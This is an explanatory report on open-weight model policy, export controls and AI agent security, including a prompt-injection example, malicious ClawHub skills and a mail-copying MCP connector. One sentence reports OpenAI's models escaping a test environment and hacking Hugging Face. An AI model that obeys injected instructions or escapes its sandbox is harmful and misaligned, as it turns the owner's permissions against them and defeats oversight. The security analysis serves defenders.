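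Hugging Face instead ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive data in-house. The model helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the days it would have expected. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that nobody else can restrict. Vetted access might have solved the same problem, but only if Hugging Face had been approved before the attack. Uren points out that the incident also gives reason to worry about open-weight models, because OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards for the test, and anyone can do the same to an open-weight model.

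The industry letter's signatories argue more broadly that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since those models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Many signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. OpenAI and Google also signed, though both sell hosted models. Anthropic is not among the signatories.

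Open models also protect users against a government that withdraws access, as Washington did with Fable 5. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai cannot have built the model in a day, so the order can only have affected its timing and marketing. The paper also reports that on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise came before the order, and OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary chatbot users.

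### The case against publishing dangerous abilities

Developers cannot recall open weights after releasing them, so critics argue that they should not publish a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe. These critics consider marginal risk today a poor guide, because people may find new uses for the model years later. The argument is stronger for biological weapons than for hacking, because software makers can fix a flaw once they know about it, but people cannot be protected from a new pathogen in the same way.

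*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course in which developers decide how openly to release each model based on a risk assessment. The report found no commonly adopted standard for making that decision. Developers can also host a model and watch how people use it before publishing the weights. Moonshot did something like this with Kimi K3, but released the weights only 11 days after announcing the model.

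The main practical objection to withholding model weights is that it works only if every capable developer agrees to do it. Two graduates replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full model. Far fewer organisations can afford to build a frontier model now, so an agreement is easier to imagine, but those organisations answer to rival governments.

### Export rules and free speech

American export law has generally not restricted published information. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule exempted any model whose maker had published it. A company could therefore need a licence to send weights to one foreign customer but not to post them publicly. Just Security published a defence of the exemption, on the grounds that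 partial limits on public information would not fully contain it and would reduce American influence. The Trump administration began to rescind the rule in May 2025.

Requiring a licence to publish weights would also raise a constitutional question. In 1999, in a case about export licences, a US appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech, but it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The comparison with weights is uncertain, because programmers read source code to learn how something works and nobody can read trillions of weights that way. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections even though the question is unsettled. In other kinds of licensing, American courts have required quick decisions and prompt judicial review. The secret framework for reviewing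 hosted models would be hard to reconcile with those requirements.

### Why the pressure falls on Chinese models

Reports that the framework exempts open models rest partly on three unnamed people quoted by Dahlkamp and colleagues, who noted that open models did not yet match the best American products. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as applying to open-weight models made by American companies. If these reports are right, the government reviews only models that their makers could withdraw after release.

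Washington has been much tougher on Chinese developers. In July the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were possible. Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that distillation could explain the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3. His doubt carries some weight because OpenAI has more reason than most companies to complain about copying.

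The House report of 20 November came out of an investigation into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The companies were using Chinese models for work such as customer service and coding. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigation focused on where the models came from, how their makers had trained them and how companies acquired them. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring a list of the AI components in a product, and building an American open-weight alternative.

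The chairs compare Chinese models with equipment from the telecommunications company Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment. Sharma thinks the comparison fails for the weights themselves, because the supplier cannot switch off a downloaded file. But customers may come to depend on the next version, which the supplier can withhold or charge for.

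A ban on Chinese models in federal work could reduce that dependence and would protect agencies from a model with hidden faults. It would do little about the report's other warning, that criminals can strip the safeguards from freely available models. The ban would cover only federal work, and criminals could strip an American model just as cheaply.

The focus on origin makes more sense politically and legally. Sharma says a true ban on downloads may be unlawful, so every restriction Congress has enacted applies to the government's own purchases, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems. American companies also want open models, and DoorDash, one of the three companies under investigation, signed the industry letter. Restricting only foreign models lets Congress respond to the security concern without opposing these companies and helps American developers compete.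 The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress in September.

### China's draft controls

China has also promoted its open models while considering limits on them. President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. That same month, Reuters reported that officials were discussing restrictions on foreign access to China's most advanced models. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse, including by systems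 that write malicious software. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes analysts who stressed keeping core technology in the country.

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, gives the thresholds for restricted models. A model qualifies if its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3 is over the size limit, but its weights would be exempt because they are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also over the limit but gets no exemption because Baidu has kept its weights private.

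The draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that developers might need approval before publishing a powerful new model. That would go further than any requirement the United States has placed on open-weight developers, and it would apply at the last point where a government can stop a model from spreading. The ministry accepted comments until 15 November.

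## AI agents: add-on stores, signing and identity checks

Both hosted and open-weight models can do more, including more harm, once someone connects them to a computer. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, files and websites. It reads its owner's request, takes an action such as opening a file or running a command, and uses the result to choose the next action, until it decides the task is done. It often has its owner's permissions, so it can read the same files and log in to the same online shops.

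PCs ran strangers' programs with the owner's powers. AI agents bring back this problem, and the stranger no longer has to supply a program. An owner might ask an agent to summarise the day's e-mail, and one message might tell any AI that reads it to forward the owner's contacts. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the owner only wanted the agent to read. The model receives the owner's request and the stranger's message as one stream of text, much as AT&T's old network mixed conversations with commands. Developers can train a model to distrust instructions in what it reads, but nobody has found a way to separate the two completely, as AT&T did with conversations and commands.

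People also deliberately install instructions written by strangers, in the form of agent add-ons called skills. A skill consists of a text file, SKILL.md, that explains how to do a task, and sometimes scripts to help. The agent loads the full text when the skill's description seems to fit the job (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, *ClawHub Security Signals*). The scripts run with all the user's permissions, like an ActiveX control and unlike a Java applet in its sandbox. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called math-calculator whose script also gave an attacker control of the computer by connecting it to the attacker's server.

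### Malicious skills

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, became popular in early 2026, and its users shared skills through a public registry called ClawHub. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), an author needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old to publish there. By comparison, Android Market had charged developers a $25 fee.

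The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that the security company Koi had examined 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 looked like useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, but told the user to install another program first, which was Atomic Stealer, malware that steals data from Macs. The attackers gave their skills names close to those of popular ones and inflated their own download counts to rank above the originals.

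Koi later raised its count of malicious skills to 824. By 5 February other analysts had traced at least 1,184 to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

Liu and colleagues found a much lower rate of malicious skills in two other registries in January. They searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and ran the 4,287 that matched in isolated containers, with fake passwords and keys planted as bait. They confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630, compared with one in eight in Koi's audit. One person or group had made more than half of them, and the registries removed all 157.

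A campaign aimed at ClawHub explains part of the gap between the two rates. The stricter test probably also missed some malware, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds.

Malicious skills have also turned up in registries that already claimed to run security checks. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detection tool that flagged 620 skills across seven registries, and human reviewers confirmed 400 of them as malicious. The 400 included 262 previously undisclosed skills in three registries that claimed to run such checks. Many of the false alarms were harmless skills that downloaded an installer from the internet, as malware often does.

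### How ClawHub screens skills

ClawHub's operators admit that skills deserve their reputation for being insecure. According to OpenClaw, the operators first used VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus engines, and automatically banned publishers of known malware. But antivirus engines look for harmful code, and the dangerous part of a skill may be an instruction written in English. A well-meaning skill can also include an instruction to run a command that wipes a company's live systems if the agent gets one option wrong.

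ClawHub now runs three scanners on each new version of a skill before publishing it. One is VirusTotal, another looks for dangerous patterns in code, and the third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, looks for hidden instructions and for skills whose behavior doesn't match their description. An OpenAI model uses the scan results and the publisher's history to label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

On 31 May 2026 the labels covered 67,453 skills. The model had labelled 206 malicious and 25,504, or 38%, suspicious. Warnings on more than a third of a store's skills give users little help in choosing. The scanners also rarely agreed, and all three flagged the same skill in only 468 cases. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, attribute this to the scanners looking for different dangers.

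An independent test suggests that the scanners also miss a lot. In *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two people judged 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best of the three scanners caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst caught 22%. The reviewers also wanted a closer look at about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged. Needing a closer look is a much lower bar than being malicious. The sample also came from a pool of only 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could reproduce, so these rates are a weak guide to the whole registry.

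ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 between March and June 2026, and 78% of the June listings had no stars or comments to help users judge them. Yet 85% of the skills whose text the researchers could read mentioned at least one sensitive action, such as running commands or using the network.

OpenClaw decides what ClawHub offers, but its control is looser than Apple's app review because owners can bypass ClawHub. They can use a documented command-line option to choose another registry, or copy a skill's folder onto their computer. NVIDIA's format for Skill Cards, the information sheets ClawHub attaches to each skill, is an open specification, but ClawHub issues the verdict on each card.

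Checks on publishers are weaker than checks on skills. ClawHub lets developers of packaged add-ons link their releases to a code repository, which shows where a release came from but not who is behind it. When Koc and colleagues took their snapshot, signing was only a proposal. On 17 May an account published two skills that spread the same malware as the winter campaign, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A registration rule like Google's for Android would probably have made the winter campaign, which needed only twelve accounts, harder to run.

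### Connectors and the Windows registry

Agents reach outside services through connectors, many of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. A connector gives the agent a list of tools, such as "send e-mail", with a description of each. An agent may follow instructions it finds in these descriptions, so a dishonest author can hide harmful instructions there, or add them after the agent's owner has approved the connector.

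In September 2025, Koi reported a malicious connector called postmark-mcp, which let agents send e-mail through the Postmark service. It worked normally for fifteen versions, and then a new version began secretly copying every message to an outside address.

Microsoft had already announced conditions for listing connectors in a registry built into Windows 11. Its *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) requires developers to sign their connectors, which lets Microsoft revoke them. Connectors must also pass security testing, and they cannot change their tools' descriptions while running. The registry entered public preview that November. By default, Microsoft runs registered connectors in a separate environment that can reach only approved resources. Another layer between the agent and the connector handles consent and keeps records.

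These rules would have helped only partly against postmark-mcp. The signature would have been valid, because the same author published the good versions and the bad one. The connector was built to send e-mail, so a sandbox would have had to allow it. Security testing might have caught the change, but only if somebody tested each new version. Revocation would have worked once someone noticed the change.

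Microsoft decides which connectors qualify, but PC owners can overrule it. *Enable or Disable Reducing Protections for Agent Connectors in Windows 11*, a forum guide, describes a setting that admits more connectors "by reducing protections" and is off by default. Microsoft also documents a command for registering a connector manually. Because MCP is open, an agent's maker can bypass the Windows registry. But if most agents on Windows come to rely on the registry, few users will find a connector that isn't in it.

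### Sandboxes for agents

A sandbox limits what a deceived agent can do. In November 2025 Microsoft was privately testing Agent workspace, which gives an agent its own Windows account and desktop without all of the owner's access. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) also describes Windows 365 for Agents, which runs agents on Microsoft's cloud computers under an employer's rules.

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code have similar protection. They can restrict what their commands can do, for example by blocking changes outside the project folder and connections to unapproved websites. The computer's owner can widen these limits or switch them off.

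Useful AI agents, like much earlier software, need access to things outside their sandboxes. An agent that tidies an inbox must be able to read and delete mail, and an attacker can use prompt injection to misuse that permission without the agent ever escaping its sandbox. Agents may also escape on their own, as OpenAI's models did when they left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

### Which agents a model company will serve

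An agent also needs a model, and most people who run a tool like OpenClaw pay a company for access to one. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside coding tools from running on its fixed-price Claude subscriptions, and in April it stopped letting subscribers use them for OpenClaw. Customers could still use Claude with these tools if they paid based on how much they used.

Anthropic said it had not designed its subscriptions for such heavy use. This is plausible, since an agent can work all day and night and a flat fee may not cover the cost. But the rule also favoured Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, which the subscriptions still covered. OpenAI, which had hired OpenClaw's creator in February, let its subscribers use OpenClaw. Anthropic did not impose the limit in response to an attack on users, and owners could get around it by paying by use, switching to OpenAI or running an open-weight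 model.

### Signed agents on the web

Websites have a different problem, which is telling agents apart from people and from each other. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, is drafting a method called Web Bot Auth. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) describes its parts, which work together as follows when a company's agent visits an online shop.

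1. The company creates a private key and a public key, and publishes the public one at a standard address on its own website.
2. The agent signs each request to the shop with the private key and says where to find the public one.
3. The shop fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. The shop admits the agent, limits it or turns it away.

A signature shows which company runs the agent but not which customer sent it. A thief might copy a signed request and send it again, so Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, recommends that signatures expire after about a minute, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*. The working group planned to finish the main specifications by 30 April 2026, but they were still drafts in September.

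Web Bot Auth will be an open standard, and the company behind an agent keeps its own key. Each website decides whether to admit the agent, unless it leaves that decision to Cloudflare's filters. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* praises the standard but objects that Cloudflare's version makes Cloudflare the arbiter. The UEFI startup specification was also open to the whole industry, but Microsoft still ended up with the key that mattered on most PCs.

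Signing is voluntary, so an agent can leave its requests unsigned and look like an ordinary browser. A site that recognises it some other way may still block it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity began over that kind of disguise. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for the user. As the assistant works on Amazon's site, it sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.

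Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise products like Comet in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label its requests in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. In a letter dated 31 October, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon told the company to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

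Perplexity replied that its users were logged in to their own accounts and could choose who helped them shop. It said Comet stored passwords only on users' devices. It also accused Amazon of wanting to keep shoppers looking at advertisements and sponsored results (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

Amazon had a commercial interest. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* notes that Amazon had its own shopping chatbot and was testing a feature that bought goods from other companies' websites. In August 2025, it had also told several AI companies' bots to stay out of its store. Its request for an honest label was reasonable, since a shop cannot easily investigate an agent's mistakes if it doesn't recognise the agent. But Perplexity had little reason to adopt a label that would get its assistant blocked.

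In March 2026 district judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that the agent entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended the order and then overturned it on 4 August.

The appeals judges concluded that Amazon would probably lose its hacking claim, because the customer is the one accessing Amazon's computers, using Perplexity's tool. They also thought an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. The ruling covers only the evidence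 so far, and Retail Insight Network reports that it leaves open other kinds of liability. On 10 September the court refused Amazon's further request to block Perplexity.

Amazon then changed its approach and, on 20 September, began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says passwords go into secure storage and Muse cannot see them. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

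On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint, in which it accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The notice that Muse's users see is based on the same argument, that an unauthorised agent breaks conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Few customers can have read those conditions with agents in mind. If the argument succeeds, a shop could use its standard terms to decide what software people may use in their own accounts, without having to show that the software did any harm.
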